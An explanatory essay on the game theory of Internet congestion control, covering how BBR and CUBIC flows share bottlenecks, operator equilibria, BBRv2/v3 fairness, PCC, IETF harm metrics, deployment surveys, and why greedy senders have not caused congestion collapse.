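BBR estimates a path's bandwidth as the highest rate at which data arrived during the last ten round trips, and its delay as the shortest recent round-trip time. The product of the two, the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), is the amount of data that fits on the path without a queue. For a link of 100 megabits per second and a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 500 kilobytes, or about 333 full-sized packets.

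The sender normally transmits at its estimated bandwidth. In one of every eight round trips it sends 25 per cent faster to look for spare capacity, and in the next it sends 25 per cent slower to drain any queue it has caused. If it has seen no shorter round trip for ten seconds, it cuts its data in flight to four packets for about 200 milliseconds, so that the queue can empty and the sender can measure the delay again. At all other times it keeps at most twice its estimated BDP in flight.

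The original version, BBRv1, barely responds to packet loss, so its penalty for loss in the earlier models would be close to zero. Its cap on data in flight restrains it instead.

### Why a few BBR flows take so much

Suppose a BBR flow gets 20 megabits per second of a full 100-megabit link, and CUBIC flows get the other 80. When the BBR sender probes at 25, the load rises to 105. If losses fall evenly, BBR gets 25/105 of the link's capacity, so it measures 23.8 megabits per second and uses this as its new estimate. The CUBIC senders lose packets and slow down. The next probe starts from a higher rate, and this repeats until BBR reaches its cap.

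The cap is also looser than BBR's designers intended. When the BBR sender pauses to measure the delay, CUBIC senders keep transmitting, and some of their packets stay in the queue. BBR then overestimates the minimum round-trip time and so allows itself too much data in flight.

How much this favours BBR depends on the size of the router's buffer, the memory that holds its queue. In a buffer smaller than one BDP, CUBIC loses packets so often that BBRv1 can starve it, as Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) note in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*. In a deep buffer, CUBIC can keep adding packets after BBR has reached its cap, so CUBIC gets the larger share of the bandwidth.

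### The operators' game

*Conjecture* (Mishra, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treated the choice as a game. Each flow belongs to an independent player who picks CUBIC or BBR and wants the highest throughput. The model assumes that players know what throughput they would get from the other algorithm if nobody else switched, because a website can compare both on its visitors.

The simplest test had two flows on a 20-megabit link, with round-trip times of 80 and 40 milliseconds. The bandwidth-delay product (BDP) of the 40-millisecond flow was 100 kilobytes. When the buffer held less than twice that amount, both flows did best with BBR. With larger buffers, up to ten times that BDP, the equilibrium was BBR for the 80-millisecond flow and CUBIC for the other. The difference arises because BBR favours flows with long round trips, while CUBIC favours those with short ones.

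For larger groups, they tried every combination of CUBIC and BBR, which limited them to 12 flows, or 4,096 combinations. They found exactly one equilibrium in each setting, and with very large buffers it was usually close to an even split between the two.

In the 2022 paper, all flows had the same round-trip time, so only the number of BBR flows mattered. Mishra and colleagues argued that an equilibrium must exist in this case. Each BBR flow gets more than an equal share of the bandwidth when few flows use BBR, and exactly an equal share when all do. If BBR flows get more than CUBIC flows at every mixture in between, every player switches to BBR. Otherwise, there is a mixture at which BBR and CUBIC flows get the same share. A player who switches from that mixture reduces the share of each flow in the group it joins, so switching doesn't help.

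### A model of the shares

To locate this mixture, Mishra and colleagues needed to predict throughput. Their model is easiest to follow for one CUBIC and one BBR flow, with the BDP as the unit of data and the minimum round-trip time as the unit of time. The buffer has size B and is nearly full, so a round trip takes 1 + B. BBR has twice its estimated BDP in flight, and its rate is steady only if the actual round-trip time is twice its estimate of the minimum. If CUBIC had an amount m in the queue when BBR took its measurement, the estimate is 1 + m. Therefore 1 + B = 2(1 + m), or

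m = (B − 1)/2.

The model also takes m to be what CUBIC has left in the queue just after it backs off. If BBR's data fills an amount b of the buffer, this gives

m + m/(m + b) = 0.7 × (B − b) × (1 + 1/B).

The left side is CUBIC's window after backing off, including its data in the queue and on the path. The right side is 0.7 times its window when the buffer is full. BBR's share of the link is b/B. For B = 3, m is 1 and b is 1.5. Both sides then equal 1.4, and each flow gets half of the link.

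In tests with one CUBIC flow, one BBR flow and buffers of 1 to 30 BDP, the model's predictions were within 5 per cent of BBR's measured throughput.

With more flows, the model treats the CUBIC flows as one group and the BBR flows as another. If all CUBIC flows back off together, the equation stays the same, so the BBR group gets the same total share however many flows it contains. The table shows what this implies for ten flows on a 100-megabit link with a buffer of 3 BDP.

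| BBR flows out of ten | Each BBR flow (Mbit/s) | Each CUBIC flow (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 25 |

When four of the ten flows use BBR, a CUBIC flow that switches to BBR raises its throughput from 8.3 to 10. When five flows use each algorithm, a flow that switches in either direction drops from 10 to 8.3, so the even split is the equilibrium.

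If CUBIC flows instead back off one at a time, more of their data stays in the queue while BBR measures the delay, and the BBR group gets a larger share. These two cases give a range for the equilibrium. Solving the model's equations for 50 flows gives the following figures.

| Buffer size (BDP) | BBR group's share at equilibrium | CUBIC flows at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63–74% | 13–19 |
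| 3 | 50–66% | 17–25 |
| 5 | 41–59% | 20–30 |
| 10 | 34–54% | 23–33 |

Mishra and colleagues tested every mixture of 50 flows ten times in each of several network settings. The equilibria they found lay within the predicted ranges, except in very deep buffers, where BBR often did not reach its cap. The results varied somewhat between trials because switching algorithms makes little difference near the equilibrium.

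The exact balance is less certain than the 5 per cent error suggests. For a 50-megabit link with a 40-millisecond round trip and a buffer of 10 BDP, an earlier model by Ranysha Ware and colleagues (2019) predicts that a BBR flow gets just over half the capacity. The newer model predicts about a third. Mishra and colleagues reported that Ware's model was off by at least 30 per cent, with errors concentrated in shallower buffers. But in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues found that its average error was about 7 percentage points of link capacity. They ran their flows for 1,000 seconds instead of two minutes and used a newer version of BBRv1. Both models predict that BBR's share falls as buffers get deeper, which is enough for the main argument.

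An operator's own trial can be misleading for the same reason that a mixture of CUBIC and BBR is stable. Suppose one operator sends all ten flows in the first table and tries BBR on two of them. Those two run four times as fast as the CUBIC flows, but if the operator then switches all ten to BBR, each gets 10 megabits per second, the same as before the trial.

### Throughput, delay and loss in a mixture

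A stable mixture is not necessarily efficient. The model assumes that the link is always full, so total throughput is the same with ten CUBIC flows, ten BBR flows or any mixture, and the players compete only over their shares of it. The price of anarchy, measured by delivery time, is therefore 1 by assumption.

Measurements broadly support this assumption about throughput. Sarpkaya and colleagues ran five BBR flows against five CUBIC or Reno flows on a 100-megabit link, and compared these mixed groups with BBR-only groups. The mixed groups used more of the link because BBR flows tend to pause at the same time to measure delay, which leaves the link partly idle. CUBIC or Reno flows use that idle capacity.

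Delay is much worse when BBR shares a link with CUBIC or Reno. In these tests, the queue then stayed long with every version of BBR, and BBR kept queues short only when it had the link to itself. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that replacing CUBIC flows with BBR flows hardly changed queueing delay until the last CUBIC flow was gone. Everyone might therefore prefer a network in which all flows use BBR, but a single operator who switches gets almost none of the reduction in delay. Mishra and colleagues so expected throughput to decide the outcome even among operators who also care about delay. They did not settle what happens if operators' preferences differ sharply.

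The players' payoffs don't include losses, so an equilibrium between CUBIC and BBR can have high or low losses, depending on the buffer and the BBR version. BBRv1 caused heavy losses in shallow buffers, where most or all players would choose it. A path with a buffer of 0.5 BDP can hold 1.5 BDP of data, but BBRv1's cap allows 2 BDP. BBRv2 and BBRv3 respond to losses and caused few, except when they shared a shallow buffer with BBRv1.

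### Rates that don't settle

Flows' rates can keep rising and falling even when no operator wants to switch algorithms. Scherrer and colleagues used control theory, the mathematics of feedback, to explain why this happens between BBRv1 and CUBIC flows.

If CUBIC's window is large when BBR measures the delay, many CUBIC packets remain in the queue. In one experiment, this made BBR's estimate of the minimum round-trip time 34 per cent too high. BBR sends aggressively for the next ten seconds, and CUBIC loses packets and shrinks its window. At the next measurement, fewer CUBIC packets are in the queue, so BBR gets a lower estimate and sends less. CUBIC's window grows again, and the cycle repeats.

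Scherrer and colleagues describe this as a function that turns CUBIC's window at one measurement into its window at the next. The function leaves one window size unchanged. They proved that this size is unstable if the function's slope around it is steeper than −1, so the rates do not settle there. Suppose the size is 100 packets and the window starts at 102. With a slope of −0.5, the next two windows are 99 and 100.5, each closer to 100. With a slope of −1.5, they are 97 and 104.5, and the swings grow until other limits stop them. Faster links, longer paths and larger buffers all make instability more likely, and Scherrer and colleagues found that practical networks often meet the condition for it.

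The swings also make sharing less fair. In tests with ten flows and a buffer of 1.5 BDP, they occurred when one to five flows used BBR, and BBR's excess share was largest in those cases. A two-minute average hides the swings, but they matter to an operator whose transfers last a few seconds, because such a transfer may fall entirely within a good or a bad phase. Both steady-state models predicted the average shares less accurately than a simulation that followed the rates over time.

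One remedy is to update the delay estimate gradually, for example by giving each new measurement a weight of one sixth. This made the swings much smaller, but the sender would take longer to detect a change in its path.

### BBRv2 and BBRv3

Google released BBRv2 in 2019. It limits data in flight to 1.25 times the estimated BDP, down from twice in the original BBR, and lowers the limit further after losses. Scherrer and colleagues found that this stops the oscillation but often leaves BBRv2 with less than an equal share.

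Mishra and colleagues repeated their 50-flow experiments with BBRv2 and again found mixed equilibria, generally with more CUBIC flows than for BBRv1 at the same buffer size. In tests by Sarpkaya and colleagues, BBRv2 got less than its fair share against CUBIC in both shallow and deep buffers, but those tests had only one CUBIC flow, often against several BBRv2 flows. The incentive to adopt BBRv2 comes from the opposite case, a few BBRv2 flows among many CUBIC flows, where Mishra and colleagues measured an advantage.

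BBRv3, released in 2023, probes for spare bandwidth more persistently. Evaluations of its fairness differ. Scherrer and colleagues found that it was stable but, like BBRv1, tended to take more than an equal share. Sarpkaya and colleagues found it close to fair in shallow buffers but at a disadvantage against CUBIC in deep ones.

The worst result comes from Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*. They ran one CUBIC flow against two BBRv3 flows on a 200-megabit link with a 160-millisecond round trip and a buffer of 0.75 BDP. CUBIC averaged 22.7 megabits per second over the three-minute run, but only 4.2 once the rates had settled, compared with an equal share of 67. Many evaluations last a minute or less, so they can miss much of the harm.

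Path length probably explains part of the disagreement. Sarpkaya and colleagues used round trips of 30 to 40 milliseconds and suggested that CUBIC recovers quickly on such paths. By CUBIC's formula, CUBIC takes about 4.5 seconds after a loss to restore a window equal to the BDP of a 50-megabit link with a 30-millisecond round trip. On the link Ware and colleagues used, it takes almost 13 seconds, so BBRv3 has more time to take over the capacity.

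Abreu, Bergeron and Aneja (2025) are more favourable to BBR in *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* and report that it coexists with CUBIC. Their own tests included downloads over a 100-megabit home connection, which provide little evidence about long paths with shallow buffers.

The router can also affect how bandwidth is divided. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel, 2025) reports that active queue management made BBRv3 and CUBIC share a Wi-Fi link more fairly in tests. FQ-CoDel, which combines active queue management with fair queueing, helped most. Fair queueing prevents an operator from gaining much bandwidth at others' expense by switching algorithms.

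### PCC: senders that experiment

BBR follows fixed rules for changing its rate, whereas PCC (Performance-oriented Congestion Control), which Mo Dong and colleagues introduced in 2015, chooses its rate by experiment. A PCC sender tries slightly higher and slightly lower rates for short periods, calculates a utility from the throughput and losses in each trial, and moves in the better direction. Because PCC senders explicitly maximise utility, the outcome depends on the utility function.

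An obvious choice is the number of delivered packets minus the number of lost ones. This is the model by Kelly, Floyd and Shenker with g = 1, in which large groups of senders lose almost half of their packets. Dong and colleagues therefore made the utility fall steeply around a loss rate of 5 per cent. For a sender with rate x and loss rate L, it is

u = x(1 − L) × S(L) − xL, where S(L) = 1/(1 + e^(a(L − 0.05))).

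With a = 100, S is 0.99 when there are no losses, 0.5 at a loss rate of 5 per cent and less than 0.01 at 10 per cent. Dong and colleagues proved that n such senders on one link have exactly one equilibrium if a is at least 100 and at least 2.2(n − 1). At that equilibrium, all senders have the same rate and lose less than 5 per cent of their packets. For ten senders with a = 100, the calculated loss rate is about 2.5 per cent.

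The penalty has to become steeper as senders are added, as it did under the oblivious router rules of Dutta and colleagues. The router imposed that penalty, whereas PCC's is part of the sender's own software, so an owner who wants more throughput can weaken it. The theorem shows that PCC senders can share a link well with each other, but it gives their owners no reason to keep the penalty.

The theorem also doesn't cover competition with CUBIC. Mishra and colleagues tested a later version, PCC Vivace, in groups of ten flows with a buffer of 2 BDP. A few Vivace flows among CUBIC flows got more than an equal share, so the argument for an equilibrium with BBR applies to Vivace too. Copa, which tries to keep delay low, got less throughput than CUBIC in every mixture, so an operator who wanted only throughput would have had no reason to adopt it.

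### What a new algorithm should show

RFC 9743 (2025) is the guidance of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Internet's main standards body, on new congestion control algorithms. As Ware and colleagues quote it, the question is whether a new algorithm "could result in more harm" to flows at the same bottleneck than algorithms the IETF has already standardised. The RFC does not require the new algorithm to share every link equally with old ones.

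Ware and colleagues measure harm as the fraction of its performance that a flow loses to competition:

harm = (throughput alone − throughput in competition)/throughput alone.

If the CUBIC flow in their 200-megabit example could have filled the link alone, the two BBRv3 flows caused it 98 per cent harm. Two additional flows would have taken 67 per cent of its throughput even if all three had shared the link equally, so Ware and colleagues subtract that amount to get what they call relative harm, which is 31 percentage points here. A common fairness index would show that the sharing was unequal, but not which algorithm got less throughput.

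The IETF requires BBRv3 to coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard. As of March 2026, *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) was still a working draft, meant to become an experimental specification. But operators don't need the IETF's approval to deploy an algorithm, and Google had already been using versions of BBR for years.

### What operators have chosen

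*The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019) examined the 20,000 most popular websites. Of those it could classify, 36 per cent used CUBIC and 22 per cent used BBR. Since BBR's users included large video sites, the census estimated that BBR already carried more than 40 per cent of Internet traffic.

In the next large survey, *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) measured 20,000 popular websites between June and October 2023. CUBIC was still the most common algorithm, and BBR's share of sites had shrunk since 2019. Some sites had gone back from BBRv1 to CUBIC. Most new adopters of BBR used BBRv2, while most early adopters that still used BBR had stayed with BBRv1. Sites seemed to prefer BBR for video and often used CUBIC for static content.

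Other companies have moved towards BBR. *CCAnalyzer* (2024) found that Akamai, which delivers content for many other companies, had largely replaced its own algorithm with BBR, while facebook.com used CUBIC. According to Ware and colleagues, all Google sites used BBRv3 by 2025.

The most recent measurements cover video. In *VCCAnalyzer*, Kaneria, Ware and Seshan (2025) identified algorithms by how they fill and drain a queue, and classified every test stream correctly in the laboratory. Of the ten services and websites they then examined, YouTube, TikTok, Twitch and HBO Max used BBRv3, and Hulu, CNN, Dailymotion and Disney+ used another form of BBR. The *New York Times* used CUBIC, and Vimeo's algorithm matched none of the known ones.

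This mixture is consistent with the prediction that BBR will not replace CUBIC completely, but it is weak evidence that operators have reached the model's equilibrium. In the model, each bottleneck has its own balance, which depends on its buffer, whereas an operator typically serves customers behind many bottlenecks. Operators also seem to choose partly by type of content, which the model leaves out, and they have options besides CUBIC and BBR. In the 2023 survey, 6 per cent of the sites used an undocumented family of algorithms, and Mishra and colleagues noted that some operators run versions of BBR they have modified to suit their own needs. An equilibrium between two fixed algorithms does not rule out an operator editing BBR to raise its cap on data in flight.

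## Why greed has not brought the Internet down

The TCP Game predicts that selfish senders with SACK or NewReno will send more and more aggressively until packet losses are very heavy. Christin and colleagues pointed out that SACK was spreading, yet nobody had observed a congestion collapse caused by misbehaving TCP senders. Researchers have since attributed this to the effort of changing the software, fear of retaliation, and a lack of competition between flows.

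### The cost of changing the software

Akella and colleagues had suggested that users find it technically difficult to make their machines greedy. Christin and colleagues expressed this idea with a looser kind of equilibrium, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its choice alone. If the effort of switching at least cancels out a gain of ε, every player keeps its current choice.

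For SACK senders, whose goodput is c × α_i/(A + α_i), the size of ε depends on how far a sender can raise α. A sender free to pick any value could take nearly the whole link, so ε would have to be almost as large as c. Christin and colleagues therefore assumed that senders probe in small steps and raise α by at most K. If n senders all start at α = 1, standard TCP is an ε-equilibrium as soon as

ε ≥ cK/n.

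With many senders the right-hand side is small, and they offered this as one possible reason why users had not turned off congestion control.

Suppose 100 flows share a link of 100 megabits per second and K is 1. The formula gives an ε of 1 megabit per second, which is only 1 per cent of the link but is a flow's entire fair share. A sender that moves to α = 2 gets 100 × 2/101 = 1.98 megabits per second, nearly doubling its rate. A one-gigabyte download then takes 67 minutes instead of 133.

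| Flows on the link | Fair share (Mbit/s) | Gain from α = 2 (Mbit/s) | Gain relative to fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0998 | 99.8% |

As flows are added, a sender's gain from switching to greedy congestion control shrinks in megabits but grows as a fraction of what the sender already has. A crowded link therefore deters switching only if switching has a real downside.

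The limit on K is also hard to defend. Most of the effort lies in altering the software at all, and after that α = 11 is as easy to set as α = 2. With α = 11, the sender in the example gets 10 megabits per second. The argument also applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones. If all 100 senders had α = 50, a sender that raised α by one more would gain only 0.02 megabits per second, so this escalated state would be much closer to equilibrium than standard TCP is. Inertia can explain why senders keep their settings, but somebody first has to choose good settings for them.

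TCP's congestion control is part of the operating system, and *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) notes that changing it is beyond a typical user but well within the reach of Microsoft, Apple or Google. A person who downloads a file also controls only the receiver, while the server's software sets the sending rate. That person could still open several connections, which takes no special skill. In the connection game, only a cost for sending or for open connections limited how many connections a player opened.

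For a company that runs servers, switching takes very little work per transfer. If a change takes 1,000 hours of work and the company handles ten million transfers a day, the work comes to about a third of a second per transfer, even when divided among only the first day's transfers. The effort of switching therefore explains the restraint of ordinary users much better than that of large companies.

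### Fear of retaliation

Christos Papadimitriou, a co-author of the TCP Game, asked in 2001 which game has TCP congestion control as its Nash equilibrium. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, answered with a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat indefinitely. Two flows share a link of 100 units, and in each round each flow either uses congestion control or does not.

| Payoffs of A and B | B uses congestion control | B drops it |
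|---|---|---|
| A uses congestion control | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| A drops it | 90, 10 | 15, 15 |

In a single round, each flow does best by dropping congestion control, but in a repeated game the other flow can retaliate later. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, or alternatively the chance that there will be a next round.

Suppose that a flow responds to greed by dropping congestion control for good. Cooperation is worth 50 in every round, or 50/(1 − δ) in total. Greed is worth 90 once and 15 in each later round, or 90 + 15δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

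δ ≥ (90 − 50)/(90 − 15) = 0.53.

If δ is the probability of another round, the expected number of rounds between the two flows need only be just over two, which is a weak requirement.

Avramopoulos names tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. With two flows and these payoffs, however, tit-for-tat is too mild to sustain cooperation. A flow that drops congestion control every other round gets 90, 10, 90, 10 and so on. This averages 50, but the 90 comes first, so the flow does better than by cooperating whenever δ is below 1.

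For larger groups, the rule is to cooperate only if everyone else did so in the previous round. With three or more players, a single greedy sender or faulty program would permanently end cooperation on a link, because all the others would drop congestion control, see each other doing so, and never go back. Real links have long carried programs without congestion control and downloads over many connections, and other senders have not responded by turning off their own congestion control.

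Senders also have trouble detecting greed. A TCP sender observes its own losses and delays, so a greedy rival looks much like several honest ones. If a sender detects a greedy rival with a fixed probability in each round and then retaliates permanently, the requirement becomes much stricter for the same payoffs.

| Chance of recognising greed per round | δ needed | Average number of rounds together |
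|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 115 |

Most flows are short and never meet the same rival again, so they have little opportunity to punish greed. The threat of punishment is even weaker if greed does less damage than the payoff table assumes. Senders with good loss recovery can keep a single link almost full even when all of them are greedy. If each then got 45 units instead of 15, δ would have to be at least 0.89 for the threat to deter greed, even with perfect recognition.

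Avramopoulos suggests that the players who fear retaliation are the content providers. This is more plausible, because their flows meet on many links for years. But providers show little sign of watching each other closely. When Philip, Athapathu and colleagues told operators about unfair outcomes involving their services, most were "genuinely surprised" (*Prudentia*, 2024). Companies reward engineers for making a service faster, but not for making it fairer to competitors. Operators have also adopted CUBIC and BBR largely for immediate gains in throughput, which is the short-sighted behaviour that Avramopoulos's account rules out.

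The repeated game has another equilibrium, in which nobody ever uses congestion control. Avramopoulos thinks players avoid it because TCP is the obvious choice: it has worked for decades, it is reasonably fair, and everyone knows the alternative is bad. In his later paper, he calls congestion control an institution, a rule people made to govern their dealings with each other.

Professional norms may well have mattered, since a small community of engineers wrote most of the software. Such norms can hold without the threat of retaliation, but they can also fade. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) describes an "increasing non-observance" of TCP-friendliness, the convention that a flow should take no more bandwidth than a standard TCP flow would under the same conditions.

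### Flows that rarely compete

In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) question whether senders' congestion control algorithms (CCAs) compete for bandwidth often enough to matter. The colleagues include Shenker, who also co-wrote the TCP Game. They argue that CCAs determine how two flows share bandwidth only if the flows cross the same link, that link is the bottleneck, and their packets wait in the same queue. They hypothesise that this combination has become rare.

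One reason is that Internet service providers (ISPs) have commercial motives to avoid congestion. Many upgrade their links to other networks early enough to keep the load below 60 to 70 per cent of capacity. At 65 per cent, traffic could grow by about half before the average load reached capacity. ISPs also limit each customer to the speed they paid for and usually keep customers' traffic apart, as cellular networks do. Greedy flows therefore mostly take bandwidth from other flows in the same household.

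Even within a household, many flows can't use more bandwidth. Short transfers often end before α or β matters. Video accounts for most of the bytes on the Internet, and a video player requests only as much data as it needs. Philip and colleagues measured maximum rates of 13 megabits per second for YouTube, 14 for Vimeo and 8 for Netflix. Together they need 35, so all three fit on a 50-megabit connection, and YouTube would gain nothing there from a more aggressive algorithm.

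The TCP Game assumes that every sender always has more data to send. A flow that needs less than its equal share gains nothing from greed, because its payoff stops rising once it has what it needs.

To see how common real competition is, Brown and colleagues examined 9,894 connections from June 2023 in the public archive of M-Lab, which collects speed tests run by Internet users. They set aside 5,761 with too few data points. Of the other 4,133, they classified 4,008 as limited by the application or the receiver and 90 as probably cellular. That left 35, less than 1 per cent, and most of those had few of the large changes in speed that might indicate a competing flow.

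This is weaker evidence than the small number suggests, because Brown and colleagues excluded any flow that the application or receiver had limited for any time at all, and so may have removed flows that competed for most of their duration. An older study they cite found that the application, the host or the receiver limited at least 60 per cent of traffic, so the network may have limited a substantial minority. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that such records cannot settle the question and proposed a direct test, which slightly varies the rate of a probe flow to see whether other traffic on the path responds. In a trial on an emulated link, the probe clearly distinguished long Reno and BBR flows from video and short transfers.

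### When two services share a link

Competition can still have a large effect where it occurs. Philip and colleagues ran pairs of live services over a link they controlled. They set the link to 8 or 50 megabits per second, with a round-trip time of 50 milliseconds and a drop-tail queue of about four times the bandwidth-delay product. They calculated each service's fair share, which is half of the link unless one of the two needs less.

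The service that did worse got a mean of 72 per cent of its fair share and a median of 84 per cent. The file-sharing service Mega did the most harm. On the 50-megabit link, its competitors averaged 63 per cent of their fair share, and in the worst case a competitor got 16 per cent. Mega and YouTube both use BBR, but YouTube was among the least harmful services. On the 8-megabit link, its competitors averaged 117 per cent of their fair share.

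BBR alone therefore doesn't explain Mega's effect. Mega opens five connections at once and its downloads have no maximum rate, whereas YouTube uses one connection and its video player can switch to a lower quality. That switch works as a second form of congestion control, and it would still reduce demand even if an operator made the sending algorithm more aggressive.

These experiments measure how much bandwidth a service can lose when it competes, while Brown and colleagues tried to estimate how often services compete. The two results are compatible because, if most flows rarely share a full queue, large differences between services can persist without endangering the network or even attracting much notice.

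### Queues that separate flows

Faster broadband can move the bottleneck, and the shared queue with it, into the home. A study of more than 22,000 paired measurements in the *Proceedings of the 2024 ACM on Internet Measurement Conference* (2024) found that Wi-Fi was always the bottleneck for users whose broadband connection was faster than 800 megabits per second. Whether a greedy flow can then slow the household's other traffic depends on the queue in the Wi-Fi router.

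FQ-CoDel would largely prevent this because it includes fair queueing. According to *State of the (Buffer)Bloat* (Taht, 2024), it has been available as open-source software since 2012 and is the default in Linux, on Apple's systems and in OpenWrt, a replacement operating system for home routers. But a fair queue protects flows only if it is at the bottleneck, so FQ-CoDel on a laptop has no effect on a queue in the ISP's equipment.

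Taht reported that most ISPs still had long, badly managed queues and that most makers of Wi-Fi equipment did not ship FQ-CoDel. ISPs can add a separate device that manages queues for all their customers, but he estimated that the four suppliers of such devices he listed together had less than 3 per cent of the ISP market. He worked for one of the four, so he had no obvious reason to understate the figure. Fair queueing thus protects some users well, but it is not common enough to explain why the Internet as a whole is stable.

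In the chat of an IETF (2025) meeting, Jason Livingood of the American ISP Comcast wrote that cable networks instead use DOCSIS-PIE, in both the customer's modem and the equipment at the ISP's end. This form of active queue management drops packets according to queueing delay. It keeps the queue short, but like the oblivious rules that Dutta and colleagues studied, it does not single out a greedy flow.

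### Two queues and a promise

L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput) is the main new approach to queueing. The router marks packets to warn of congestion, and senders respond in small steps. Because marking a packet loses no data, routers can do it freely. *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations* (Livingood, 2026) reports that a Reno flow at 100 megabits per second with a 50-millisecond round trip gets a congestion signal every 28.5 seconds, while an L4S flow gets one every 12.5 milliseconds.

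L4S senders label their packets, and the router puts these in a separate queue from ordinary traffic. On Comcast's network, better queue management first reduced the 99th-percentile delay for downloads under load from about 65 milliseconds to 33. The separate queue then reduced it to about 18 milliseconds for L4S traffic.

Deployment of L4S is growing but uneven. *A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi* (2026) describes Comcast as the first ISP to offer L4S on cable connections, in early 2025. By January 2026 it was available in more than ten million Comcast customers' homes, according to Livingood. T-Mobile has begun to use L4S on its American 5G network, and Charter was introducing it in May 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Spectrum Creates Ultra-Low-Latency Internet* (2026) reported. As of October 2025, Vodafone had only just held its first trial on a live home connection, according to ISPreview's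 *Vodafone and Nokia Trial Lag Busting L4S Tech on Live Home Broadband* (2025).

In L4S, many flows share each of the two queues. Livingood describes the label as a promise by the application to slow down quickly when it receives marks. He argues that senders have no incentive to use the label dishonestly, because both queues share the same capacity and the label brings no extra bandwidth. But a sender that uses the label could still gain bandwidth by ignoring the marks, because honest senders in the same queue would slow down to make room for it.

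A sender in the ordinary queue can also harm L4S senders. DualPI2, a standard design for L4S routers, links the two queues so that congestion in the ordinary queue also produces more marks in the L4S queue. This link is meant to keep sharing fair when both kinds of sender respond to congestion. If an ordinary sender barely reacts to drops, L4S senders may have to slow down the most. *When Coupling Backfires* (2026) is about a problem of this type, in which BBR degrades L4S under DualPI2. L4S therefore reduces delay when senders cooperate, but unlike fair queueing, it still relies on that cooperation.

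### Who controls the sender

That cooperation now depends on fewer decision-makers, who can change their software more easily. QUIC, a newer protocol that YouTube and many other services use, normally runs inside the application instead of the operating system. A company that makes an app and runs its servers can change congestion control at both ends with an ordinary software update.

Brown and colleagues observe that companies have used this freedom to develop proprietary algorithms that are more aggressive and suited to particular applications, and they expect the trend to continue. Among the services that Philip and colleagues tested, YouTube's video servers used one version of BBR and its web pages another, Microsoft's OneDrive used an extended version of CUBIC, and Microsoft Teams used an unknown algorithm. For large companies, the switching cost that Christin and colleagues relied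 on has therefore almost disappeared.

Large companies do have a reason for restraint that a single user lacks, because their flows often compete with each other. Suppose ten SACK flows share a link and one company doubles α for all its flows. Its total goodput rises by 82 per cent if it owns one flow, 33 per cent if it owns five, and only 5 per cent if it owns nine. The incentive to be greedy is therefore weakest for a company that already supplies most of the traffic on a link and strongest for a small service competing with a dominant one.

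Concentration also makes mistakes more serious. In 2002, a greedy user could alter one machine at a time, whereas a provider today can deploy a badly behaved algorithm across a large part of the Internet within days, even without selfish intent.

### When links fill up

The argument that flows rarely compete depends on spare capacity, and some networks have little. Brown and colleagues cite research on very slow links where the path holds less than one packet per flow. These links are most common in rural areas and developing countries, and timeouts on them can shut out some flows for around 20 seconds at a time. ISPs in these regions also often separate their customers' traffic, but Brown and colleagues regard the question as open.

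Fast networks can also run short of capacity. In 2014, the links between Netflix and Comcast were too small for the video traffic that crossed them. Brown and colleagues do not count this as competition between algorithms, because the player limits each video stream, and the companies resolved the dispute by agreeing to add capacity. During the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, networks in Europe and the United States also enlarged their connections at exchange points by up to 20 per cent. In both cases the remedy was investment, which took time.

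If demand grew faster than capacity, or ISPs stopped upgrading in time, more flows would share full queues. Video players would still lower their quality, but people downloading large files would have a strong incentive to use greedy senders. The effort of switching would restrain only individual users, and retaliation would be as difficult as before. Separating traffic by customer would still protect households from each other at the access link, but not on an overloaded link between networks where the router uses one drop-tail queue for everybody.

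Fair queueing on those links would not depend on spare capacity or goodwill, but a service like Mega could still get five shares by opening five connections. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* proposes Recursive Congestion Shares, a framework in which commercial arrangements between networks and their customers determine the shares, and a flow's bandwidth does not depend on its congestion control algorithm. The evidence for it so far comes from game-theoretic calculations, simulations and emulated networks.
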